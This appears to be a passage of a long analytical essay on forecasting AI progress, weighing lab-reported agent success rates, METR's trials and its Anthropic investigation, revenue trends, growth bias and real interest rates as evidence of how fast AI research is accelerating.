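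The meaning of "AGI" varies even more. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median date of 2050, conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. They were forecasting when most panelists would agree that AI outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is a much stricter standard than automating AI research. Questions about what other people will think are also easy to misreport. The Institute corrected its account of an earlier question of this kind after titotal pointed out that panelists were asked to predict the panel's later verdict, not the chance of the outcome.

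Forecasters who do well in one field may not do well in another. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about the years up to 2026. The scenario's technical predictions, including chatbots, models that write notes to themselves while reasoning, and AI agents, mostly held up, but its predictions about politics, geopolitics and culture mostly did not.

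Almost all of these tests also come from a period when AI progress sped up. Since 2024, someone who knew nothing about AI but always forecast slightly faster progress than the experts would have beaten most of them. The same approach would do worse than the experts' forecasts if progress slowed.

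## Evidence from AI laboratories: real tasks and the speed of research

AI companies can check how often their models finish ordinary work and whether those models have sped up research. Outsiders mostly have to infer both from benchmarks. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google published some of their own figures, and Anthropic let METR examine its internal data. Agents did much worse at real research tasks than their benchmark results implied, but METR concluded that they had probably helped to double the pace of progress at Anthropic.

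### OpenAI's record of its own tasks

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported how often coding agents succeeded at the tasks the company's researchers gave them between January and July. OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the outcomes. It grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have taken, whereas METR times people on most of its tasks. OpenAI's "researchers" also include people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

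The published success rates leave out tasks with an uncertain outcome. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain, the reported success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%. A person also intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

OpenAI's November update, also called *Research acceleration*, reports how often agents finished tasks on their own:

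| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success depended as much on the kind of work as on its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one. Their lowest success rate was 25%, for writing code for the systems that run finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the update, also gives rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models train. Some of the lowest rates were for programming, where benchmark results have been most impressive.

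Such large differences make the overall trend sensitive to which tasks researchers delegate. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks, and never improve. If monitoring grows from 30% of the tasks to 60%, the overall success rate still rises from 41% to 57%. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), OpenAI warned that such changes may explain part of the improvement. The concern applies to OpenAI's September figures, in which technical help and monitoring were among the uses that had grown most since January.

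Changes in which tasks researchers delegate can also hide progress. According to the same September post, researchers were handing over longer and more high-level tasks. If they keep the difficult two-hour tasks for themselves until a better model arrives, the new model faces a harder set of two-hour tasks than the old one did. OpenAI's overall figures don't separate improvements in the models from changes in the tasks, but testing old and new models on the same sample of past tasks would.

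### Naam's estimate of 16 minutes

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam used these figures to estimate an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes for OpenAI on real work. He estimated about nine minutes for Google, using a similar chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Time horizons estimated from ECI scores were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google, which implies benchmark horizons of about 9 and 6 hours. Google's chart covers only one period, so it can't show how fast Google's agents are improving.

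Applying METR's formula to OpenAI's success rates gives a rough check of Naam's figure. In the formula, the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time task length doubles. The calculation below treats tasks in the two groups as taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints of their ranges on a logarithmic scale.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
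| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The October figure matches Naam's partly by luck, because his includes an upward adjustment. Agents became much better at long tasks, but the calculation gives little improvement in the length they can handle reliably. Naam likewise found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either the METR trend or the original *AI 2027* scenario predicted.

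The 80% row, however, is sensitive to small changes in the data. The 16-minute horizon is far shorter than the tasks used to estimate it, which take at least two hours, so it depends heavily on how steeply success falls with length. If the October success rate for the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes and its doubling time about six months. The horizon would be *longer* despite the lower success rate because the fitted curve would be steeper. The same change would move the 50% horizon only from 2 hours 13 minutes to 2 hours 21 minutes. Naam could also use OpenAI's other length groups, so his estimate should be less sensitive to such changes.

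### Impossible tasks and fast experts

Naam raised OpenAI's figure because the model doesn't cause every failure. Researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or unsolvable tasks, and the agents' tools sometimes break. He says the uncertainty about this adjustment doesn't change his overall conclusions much.

The adjustment can change an 80% horizon a lot. If a quarter of all tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed at only 75% and would have no 80% horizon. If instead 15% of the tasks in the calculation above were impossible in both months, the 80% horizon on the remaining tasks would be 17 minutes in March and 34 minutes in October, doubling about every seven months instead of every 19. That adjustment would not close a 33-fold gap, but it would remove most of the apparent slowdown.

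Differences in human speed could explain more of the gap. METR's task lengths are for newcomers to a project, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers in its small experiment. If OpenAI's estimates describe how long its own specialists would take, a 16-minute task there might take an outsider between 80 minutes and almost five hours. Naam accepts a difference of up to tenfold, which at its upper limit would leave a gap of about 3.3 times. But if the classifier estimated the time for a competent newcomer, human speed would explain none of the gap.

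The gap also looks larger at the 80% level than at 50%. At 50%, GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours on METR's tasks is about 18 times the 2 hours 13 minutes in the table. Real work has more causes of failure that have little to do with task length, such as a missing permission or a misunderstanding about what the researcher wanted. These make the success rate fall more gradually as tasks get longer, which lowers the 80% horizon more than the 50% one.

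A constant 33-fold gap would only delay a forecast. It equals about five doublings, so if both horizons doubled every four months, real work would lag the benchmark by about 20 months. Naam concedes that exponential growth would soon make up such a difference, so his stronger claim is that the gap is widening. If the benchmark horizon doubles every four months and the real one every five, the gap grows by about half each year, from 33-fold to 50-fold after one year and 76-fold after two. The data so far cover only seven months and a changing set of tasks, and OpenAI revised its method between the two posts. They are enough to show that benchmark hours cannot be read directly as hours of real research, but not enough to establish how fast a reliable horizon grows.

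### METR's trials with programmers

A benchmark can overstate practical ability because work that a colleague would reject can still pass. METR (2025) ran an agent on a few real software tasks and found that its code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a manual review. The tasks came from a randomised trial in which METR tested whether AI saved experienced programmers time.

In that trial, which ran from February to June 2025, developers listed tasks on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for which of them they could use AI. With AI, tasks took 19% longer (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who between them worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results in February:

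| Trial | Change in time with AI | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR called the later data an unreliable guide to the effect of AI, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without it. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20.

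A few missing tasks of that kind can hide most of the benefit. If nine tasks need five hours each with or without AI, and a tenth needs 20 hours without it and two with it, a trial of all ten would show that AI cuts the total from 65 hours to 47, or by 28%. A trial without the tenth task would show no effect. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people. Developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long any single task had taken.

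The trials therefore show that longer time horizons did not immediately make expert programmers faster. In early 2025 the best models already had horizons of about an hour on METR's tasks, but they still slowed down people who knew their code well. METR thinks AI probably did speed up developers by early 2026, but the trials don't show by how much. Measuring the speedup also gets harder as agents become more useful, because fewer people are willing to work without them.

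Like its trials, METR's benchmark work has moved towards less tidy tasks. Besides the unsuccessful attempts to design evaluations, the November update by Kinniment and colleagues included a task in which models scored philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that the models did worse than people. Developers can easily train a model on work that a computer can check, but training is harder when success is ill-defined or takes months to see, as when choosing a research direction. Models could therefore keep improving at checkable tasks for a long time without a similar improvement in judgment.

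### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Agents that fail at most long tasks can still speed up research if people give them enough short ones. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, to find out whether this had happened there. According to the passages that thezvi reproduces, METR's staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, data on code and spending, and internal surveys. They also did about 15 interviews, though some sensitive topics were off limits and Anthropic withheld a few items.

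METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate rests partly on the 1.9-fold speed-up on Anthropic's version of the ECI, and partly on evidence that the public can't see.

The finding went against METR's expectations. Research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute, so METR thought a marked acceleration would require a remarkable increase in some other input, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report. Most of the METR staff on the project came to accept the estimate of about twofold, but they still disagreed among themselves.

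Anthropic's own estimates had been lower. Its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, and the later card for Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7. METR's figure also covers newer, unreleased models, and The Indian Express lists three that finished training between July and October. This makes the result more current but harder to check, because outsiders can't test those models.

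METR gives several reasons why 1.9 may be too high. The index covers tasks with checkable answers, and Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow. If normal progress was 20% faster than the earlier scores suggest, the speed-up falls from 1.9 to about 1.6. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. A company that is behind can copy methods others have already proved, but only until it catches up. METR also gives reasons why its estimate may be too low, including signs that some growth rates had risen again in recent months.

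A more basic weakness is that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's report of about 100 pages. METR could publish its conclusions freely and disclose which of them relied on redacted material, but it acknowledges that the public has to trust its judgment more than is ideal. Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could have given others "a roadmap" for going faster.

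METR does have some independence. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that donations fund METR and that it accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models. METR also criticised Anthropic, its host, concluding that the company's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration. McCandlish, who had seen the missing evidence, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said the exact effect of AI was hard to determine.

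### How much faster do researchers become?

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than METR does. In informal polls on the company's Slack, users of its best internal model estimated, on average, that AI made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

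The second reason could reconcile the numbers even if the employees are right. If half of the time between one improvement and the next is spent waiting for experiments, doing the other half 12 times as fast shortens the whole process to 54% of its former length, which makes progress only 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast people could at most double the speed of progress, unless they also found ways to run fewer or shorter experiments. OpenAI likewise said in its September post that it expects the tasks hardest to automate to become the bottlenecks.

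But a survey at OpenAI casts doubt on the 12-fold figure. The company asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. By simple arithmetic, researchers whose agents made them 12 times as productive should be willing to give up more than 90%. The two companies use different models, and researchers may value colleagues for more than their output. Still, the median answer implies a gain closer to 1.7-fold (1 ÷ 0.6) than to 12-fold.

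In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025 and twofold in March 2026. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew that people had previously overestimated how much AI sped them up. METR's first trial, which covered March 2025, found that AI slowed developers down, but it measured speed rather than value and involved different people.

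Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. In a personal note on METR's website, Kwa (2026) argues that, on standard economic assumptions, this implies coding agents alone more than doubled each researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree. Kwa's argument holds only if a line of code written in 2026 is worth as much as one written in 2024.

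Suppose, for example, that research output is proportional to the cube root of the amount of useful code, with everything else unchanged. Eight times as much useful code then doubles research output (8^(1/3) = 2). If the total amount of code rises eightfold but half of it is padding, useful code rises only fourfold and research output rises by a factor of about 1.6.

Accounts of where ideas come from suggest a more modest role for AI than the code figures do. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. Some of those who worked on the initial training of GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his main idea had started to work well only after Codex suggested a change. At Anthropic, Claude "led" 26% of AI research and development in August, meaning it could do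 most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. According to Infobae, none of the tasks Anthropic measured ran without supervision.

### Better AI or bigger budgets?

METR attributes about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI, but is very uncertain about this figure. At that share, AI alone would have made progress 1.24 times as fast if overall progress is 1.3 times as fast as before, and 2.6 times as fast if overall progress is three times as fast. METR adds that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

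One possible cause of the acceleration other than AI is extra compute for experiments, which Tadepalli calculates could have made progress 1.24 times as fast. If the total speed-up was 1.9 times, extra compute would account for roughly a quarter of the acceleration, slightly more than METR leaves for all causes other than AI.

According to Naam's summary, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though they leave open how much AI contributed. The apparent conflict with METR's 80% may come partly from different ways of counting the same money.

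Suppose better models make each dollar spent on agents twice as useful, and the company responds by tripling its spending on them. The agents then contribute six times as much work. An economist who tracks inputs would attribute more of the rise to spending, which tripled, than to usefulness per dollar, which only doubled. Someone who asks what would have happened without the better models might attribute nearly all of the rise to them, since the company would hardly have tripled its spending on agents that were half as useful.

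The distinction matters for an extrapolation because the two parts have different limits. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. Twelve more months of growth at that rate would bring the figure to about $780,000 per researcher per day. Long before then, OpenAI would have to make its agents cheaper or slow the growth in their use. If much of the recent acceleration came from this growth in use, the acceleration will fade as spending levels off, even if better models prompted the spending.

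The link between agent use and progress can also look weak in OpenAI's results. Its agents did 11 times as much work per researcher in October as in May. Yet its best models have gained only 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's own version of the ECI, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. That is 1.17 times the 14 points a year that Epoch estimates for the industry since late 2024, far below Anthropic's ratio of 1.9. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* notes that OpenAI's measures of research activity do not by themselves establish faster scientific progress.

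But an average since August 2025 could hide a recent acceleration. If OpenAI gained 14 points a year for the first nine months, it would have needed about 21 a year from May to October to reach the reported average. Progress would then have become 1.5 times as fast just as agent use began to grow rapidly. The comparison also mixes two versions of the index, and OpenAI's models score higher on the company's own version. A month-by-month series on one fixed index would be better evidence of whether progress sped up than any of the figures on agent use.

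### What feedback would do to the doubling time

Even if AI caused most of the acceleration at Anthropic, progress may not have become self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that each ECI point raised research productivity by 9%, below the 15% threshold for self-sustaining progress. One can think of this threshold as the rate at which research gets harder. If each point takes 15% more effort than the last but makes researchers 15% more productive, a constant supply of people and chips produces points at a constant speed.

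The table uses that simplified reading. It starts from progress of 15 points a year, equivalent to three doublings of the 80% horizon, and then assumes all outside inputs stop growing.

| Productivity gain per ECI point | Time for the first 15 points | Time for the next 15 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 years | 28 years |
| 9% | 18 months | 3.4 years |
| 15% | 1 year | 1 year |
| 20% | 9 months | 5 months |

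With no feedback, progress almost stops once the inputs stop growing. With feedback of 9%, the doubling time of the horizon rises from 4 months to an average of about 6 months over the first 15 points and 14 months over the next 15. Feedback of today's estimated strength would therefore soften a slowdown but not prevent it. With feedback of 20%, each doubling takes less time than the one before, so a forecast with a fixed doubling time would soon underestimate progress.

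Growing inputs can hide these differences. To keep gaining 15 points a year, a company without feedback would have to increase its effective research effort about eightfold every year, while a company with feedback of 9% per point would need only about a 2.2-fold increase. Both would produce the same straight line on the ECI and the same exponential in time horizon. They could be distinguished only by a change in inputs or by direct evidence about how research works inside each company.

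Cunningham and colleagues made their estimate in September, before METR published its report. A higher speed-up may justify a figure above 9%, but METR's result doesn't provide that figure, because the rate of progress can double while feedback grows from very weak to moderate and then stay at the new level. If a measure's horizon had been doubling every four months, a lasting speed-up of 1.9 would shorten the doubling time to about two months. If a temporary rise in spending caused the speed-up, the doubling time would later lengthen again.

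Deliberate restrictions could slow the inputs too, though perhaps less than expected. When OpenAI tightened security around its Astra models in August, the computing power it assigned to reinforcement learning on them fell by 59% in a week. Researchers shifted computing power to other models, making up for about 85% of the drop.

METR found no sign that limits on algorithms, compute or data would stop progress at Anthropic within the next 12 months. If that is right, a forecaster can expect at least one more year of rapid growth without deciding how strong the feedback is. But METR changed its mind about these limits several times as it received more detailed information, and Anthropic redacted the analysis behind METR's final view.

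## What comparisons with investing and markets can show

Both sides of the argument about AI trends make comparisons with finance. Sceptics say nobody should buy a share just because its price has been rising. Believers in the trend compare doubters to savers who underestimate compound interest. Some economists have also tried to work out from interest rates what investors expect of AI.

### Does a rising line need an investment thesis?

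In *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Schubert (2026) argues that revenue is the least theoretical evidence about the future of AI because it is what customers pay, whereas a benchmark is only useful if it measures the right thing. He thinks talk of a bubble applies better to share valuations than to purchases by people who use AI every day. Very slow progress would require revenue growth to fall dramatically, he argues, and the burden of proof is on those who expect such a fall.

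Yarrow Bouchard, the most persistent critic in the comments, answered that the same revenue would also be consistent with an investment bubble, or with useful products that never lead to general AI. Bouchard called extrapolation without a causal explanation "mysticism". Before buying a share, an investor needs a thesis about what will make the company more valuable, and evidence for it. Extending the last three years of the share's price by another three isn't enough.

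Anthropic's annualised revenue was the main example. It had grown 300-fold in about three years, from $100 million in 2023 to $30 billion in spring 2026. Bouchard calculated that three more years of growth at that rate would take it to $9 trillion, and six years would take it to $2.7 quadrillion, about 24 times the world's output.

Anthropic's revenue run rate had just tripled in a quarter, equivalent to about 80-fold growth a year. Even JoshYou, who defended the trend, said it would be stupid to project that rate to December. Still, fast-growing software companies' growth rates usually fall by a third to a half each time revenue doubles, whereas Anthropic's had risen. Bouchard offered to bet that the run rate would be below $125 billion, the figure implied by the three-year trend, at the end of 2026 and below $200 billion on 1 June 2027.

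The table compares that trend, 6.7-fold growth a year, with the run rates in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*.

| Date in 2026 | Three-year trend | Actual run rate |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March | $30 billion | $30 billion |
| 30 September | $78 billion | $71 billion |
| 31 October | $91 billion | $81 billion |

The line that gives an absurd answer for 2032 was only about 12% too high after seven months. Bouchard is still likely to be right about December, since another two months at October's pace would bring the run rate to about $105 billion. The June bet is much less certain, because the run rate would reach $204 billion if it kept growing by 14% a month, as it did in October, but only $151 billion if it grew by $10 billion a month.

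But Anthropic's revenue growth has slowed. Quarterly growth was 132%, 144% and then 47% in the first three quarters of 2026, according to Income Magazine's *Anthropic raportează venituri trimestriale de 17 miliarde de dolari* (2026). Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (2026) reports that the company warned in its latest filing that growth may slow sharply.

An investor could start a thesis by splitting revenue into two factors, spending on compute and revenue per dollar of that spending. According to the figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about 13 times as high as a year earlier, while its spending on compute and infrastructure was 4.3 times as high. Revenue per dollar of that spending therefore tripled, from about 58 cents to $1.77.

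Spending can keep growing for as long as suppliers can build data centres and Anthropic can pay for them. Revenue per dollar of spending probably has less room to grow, because customers can switch to a competitor if prices rise, and a company can move a chip from training models to serving customers only once. If revenue per dollar stopped rising and spending kept growing at the same pace, revenue would grow 4.3-fold a year, close to the third quarter's annualised pace of 4.6-fold. This breakdown could turn out to be wrong, but forecasters can use it to see what to watch, which they can't do with the trend line alone.

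Defenders of extrapolation reply that a regular trend is some evidence even when nobody can explain it. Explanations usually cover only the causes that people have noticed, and listing those causes and their limits makes obstacles easier to imagine than the methods that will get round them. Farmer and Lafond's cost forecasts used no information about why costs fell, and they were unbiased up to 11 years ahead, so "mysticism" is too strong a word. But extending Spain's earlier economic growth from 2009 would have produced badly wrong forecasts for a decade. Both sides can agree that an unexplained trend deserves some weight, but less than a good account of its causes.

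Another commenter, Matrice Jacobine, said that other organisations had also found a doubling time of about four months for AI time horizons. Bouchard doubted that this answered the criticism of METR, since at least one of those organisations had copied METR's method. Jacobine replied that the tasks and the people who supplied the timings were different. Such replications make it less likely that the trend is an accident of METR's task suite, but they don't show what causes it.

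Bouchard had a better objection to one use of the revenue trend. Some people argue that the trend is evidence that general AI is coming, because revenue of many trillions would be impossible without it. But the sandwich chain Jersey Mike's has been growing by about 15% a year, and if that continued, its sales would eventually exceed the present US economy. The same reasoning would make its growth evidence that it will invent general AI, which nobody concludes.

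The example works less well once the dates are added. Bouchard said the chain would need 30 years, but at that rate it would need about 60, and the trend is based on only three years of data. Anthropic would need about three years at the trend of its past three. That is still a bold forecast, especially now that growth has slowed. But by Lindy's law, Anthropic's trend would have an even chance of lasting that long, while the sandwich chain's would have only about a 5% chance of lasting 60 years.

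### Why traders remove trends from share prices

Investment funds warn in their advertisements that past performance does not guarantee future results. This is true of share prices for a specific reason, which is that traders remove a predictable rise by acting on it. Suppose a share costs $100 and everyone can see from its chart that it will cost $110 next month. Traders will buy it now, pushing the price close to $110 today. The remaining price changes are mostly the effect of news, which by definition nobody could foresee.

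Nothing similar can happen to a time horizon. If every forecaster expects the horizon of the best models to double in the next four months, no one can raise today's horizon by buying next spring's model now. Expectations can still affect the trend. Investors who believe in it may pay for more chips, which helps it continue, and governments may restrict development because they fear it. But neither response cancels the trend automatically, as trading does.

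Traders can bid up the shares of companies they expect to benefit from AI progress. If investors already expect Anthropic's revenue to grow fivefold, its share price reflects that growth, and a buyer earns an ordinary return even if the forecast is right. So an investor can trust METR's trend completely and still have no reason to expect AI shares to beat the market.

The price also reflects what investors expect. Anthropic is seeking a valuation of about $1 trillion in its share sale. Under Bouchard's assumptions, if revenue did reach $9 trillion in 2029, the company would be worth $4.6 trillion now, even when valued at only one times that revenue and discounted at a steep 25% a year. Investors who value the company at $1 trillion can therefore give that outcome at most a 22% chance, and less if they think the company would be worth anything in other cases.

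Many investors ignore the warning about past performance. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, analysed 1,283 weekly contests in which people ranked ten shares by how well they expected them to perform the following week. The participants favoured shares that had recently risen, and gave most weight to the latest week. Returns over such short periods tend to reverse, so last week's winners did slightly worse on average. GPT-4o, given 12 weeks of returns for the same shares without their names, made the same mistake, and its rankings were negatively related to the next week's returns.

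Extrapolation failed in these contests because weekly returns don't persist, so its failure doesn't show that people who extend AI trends are making the same mistake. Chen and colleagues also generated artificial returns and varied how strongly each value depended on the previous one. GPT-4o extrapolated too much at every level of persistence, and the excess was larger for the less persistent series, as earlier research had found for people. The mistake is to see a trend in a series that hardly has one. METR's series has kept rising since 2019, so the question for AI is how fast it will rise and for how long.

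The contest participants' tendency to give too much weight to the latest observation is a more useful warning. AI forecasters did much the same when they turned against superexponential growth after GPT-5 and towards it after Opus 4.6, each time on the basis of one noisy measurement.

### Mistakes about compound growth

People who trust AI trends have a psychological explanation for why others don't. The Foundation for American Innovation's *empiricists vs extrapolators* calls the repeated underestimation of AI progress "exponential blindness". Its example is the S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data. It says new models from OpenAI and Anthropic contradicted that curve on the day the preprint appeared.

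People do tend to underestimate compound growth. Someone who forgets about compounding would expect $10,000 at 7% a year to grow to $31,000 in 30 years, but it would grow to about $76,000.

Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, linked this kind of error to people's finances. They used an American survey that asked people to estimate the total they would repay on a $1,000 purchase over 12 monthly instalments, and the interest rate that implied. Repaying $1,200 implies an annual rate of about 35%, because the borrower owes the full $1,000 only for the first month, but someone may well answer 20%. Most people underestimated the rate, and households with larger errors tended to borrow more and save less.

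Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, paid a representative sample of Americans for correct answers to questions about growing assets. They estimated that about a third of people ignored compounding altogether. In an experiment on epidemics during the Covid pandemic, Schonger and Sele (2020) found that people made smaller errors when told how long cases took to double than when told a percentage growth rate. METR is therefore right to report doubling times.

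In all these studies the researchers know the right answer, because they chose a process that compounds and fixed its rate, so the participants' mistakes are mistakes of arithmetic. With AI, the rate and the shape of the curve are in dispute, and experiments on savers can't settle either. Someone who expects AI progress to slow may understand compound growth but doubt that the supply of chips or ideas will last. Ge and colleagues, for example, predicted a plateau but had also fitted exponentials.

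An underestimate of AI progress also doesn't prove that the forecaster had the bias. Anyone who extended METR's original trend to Claude Opus 4.6 compounded correctly but used a doubling time that was too long. Todd's habit of treating benchmark scores as if they rose in a straight line is closer to what the experiments measure.

One could test forecasters for the bias by asking them for both a doubling time and a forecast. Someone who believes that the horizon doubles every seven months should expect it to be about 11 times as long in two years. If they say 4.4 times, they have added the same amount every seven months instead of doubling. If they say 11 and turn out to be wrong, their mistake is in their view of AI. Without such a test, people can use "exponential blindness" to dismiss any doubt about the trend without answering it.

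### Real interest rates as a forecast of AI

In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed using real interest rates, which are interest rates adjusted for inflation, to find out whether investors expect transformative AI. People who expect AI to make them much richer in ten years, or to kill everyone, have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. Less saving and more borrowing push real rates up, so if investors expect transformative AI, rates should rise well before it arrives.

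Share prices are harder to interpret. Faster growth raises future profits, but higher interest rates make those profits worth less today. A profit of $100 in ten years is worth $74 now at 3% and $32 at 12%, so profits would have to be 2.3 times as large to keep share prices the same.

Economists often express the link between growth and interest rates like this:

real interest rate = ρ + γ × g

Here ρ (rho) is people's impatience, g is the growth of consumption, and γ (gamma) is how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and consumption grows by 2% a year, the rate is 3%. If growth rises to 20%, the rate is 21%. A yearly risk of extinction works like additional impatience, so a risk of 1% a year adds about one percentage point to the rate.

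Chow and colleagues supported the theory with data from many countries, which showed that real interest rates were higher when people expected faster growth. At no point did people in any of those countries expect growth of 20% a year, so applying the theory to growth that fast means extrapolating far beyond the evidence. Long-term real rates were low at the time, so Chow and colleagues concluded that either investors did not expect transformative AI within the next few decades or the market was badly wrong.

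The formula is simple if everyone is certain about the future, but investors have to allow for several possibilities. Suppose an AI boom would bring five years of ordinary 2% growth followed by five years of 20% growth. A bond that pays an inflation-adjusted $100 in ten years would be worth $74 today without the boom and $30 if the boom were certain. With a 10% chance of a boom, it would be worth 0.9 × 74 + 0.1 × 30, or about $70. The next table converts such prices into yearly interest rates.

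| Chance of the boom | Ten-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.6% |
| 25% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 6.5% |
| 100% | 12.0% |

A small chance of a huge change has little effect on interest rates. Even a 10% chance of extinction within the decade would reduce the value of a ten-year bond by only a tenth, which adds about one percentage point a year to its rate. High rates would be strong evidence that investors expect a boom, but rates near 3% are compatible with investors thinking a boom has a 10% chance.

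By late 2026 real rates were much higher than they had been for most of the past two decades. The ten-year US real yield was 2.91% on 2 December (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026). *US-Anleihen* (2026), a German report on the bond market, says the yield had risen by about one percentage point in a year. The report also says that a November auction of ten-year inflation-protected bonds brought the highest yield for that maturity since July 2002. If AI explained the whole rise over the year, the calculation above would imply that the chance of a boom had gone from zero to about 16%.

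The level of the rate is even harder to interpret than the rise, because the interpretation depends on ρ, the measure of impatience. If ρ is 1%, a real yield of 2.91% suggests that investors expect no boom. If ρ is zero, the ordinary rate would be 2%, and the same yield would imply a 15% chance of a boom. Economists can't measure impatience accurately enough to choose between these values. The ten-year real yield was higher in January 2000, at 4.41%, and no explosive growth followed.

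Comparing bonds of different lengths avoids part of this problem, because impatience affects them all in the same way. On 23 November, real yields were 2.58% for five years, 2.78% for ten and 3.19% for thirty. Ignoring some details of how the bonds pay interest, this implies a real rate of about 3.0% from 2031 to 2036 and 3.4% for the twenty years after that. If investors were confident that AI would transform the economy in the early 2030s, the rate for those years should be far above the rate for the years before. Rates do rise slightly for later years, but lenders usually want some extra return for tying up their money for longer.

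Other causes can also explain much of the recent rise. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, found that the increase in ten-year yields since February was mostly in real rates, so investors were not just seeking compensation for higher inflation. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government deficits. He treats a fall in AI shares in early November, when investors began to worry about tighter rules for data centres, as a natural experiment. If the AI build-out had been holding long-term yields up, they should have dropped then, but they barely moved.

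That evidence is useful, but it covers only one week. When technology shares fell again on 25 November, the ten-year yield did drop, by a tenth of a point. A portfolio manager quoted in a later article, also titled *US-Anleihen*, attributed this to cheaper oil and investors seeking safety. Neither episode separates investors' beliefs about AI in the 2030s from other influences on the yield.

AI could also raise interest rates without anyone expecting it to transform the economy. Companies are borrowing to build data centres now, and they compete for loans just as much whether they plan to run today's chatbots or are trying to build a superintelligence. Philip Jefferson, vice chair of the US central bank, said in November that data centre construction was pushing up demand and inflation, and traders were almost certain that the bank would raise its own rate in December.

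Some critics doubt that bond prices contain much information about AI. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, a post about the response to *AI 2027*, used the interest-rate argument against forecasts of general AI by 2030. Commenters objected that the post dismissed METR's chart for having too few points, then relied on a single number that responds to many things, including trade policy and deficits. One added that the big institutions that set bond prices mostly don't think about general AI, so they would act the same way whether it was 5 or 20 years away. The post's author answered that neither method was reliable, and in 2026 added a note saying "It looks like I was wrong!"

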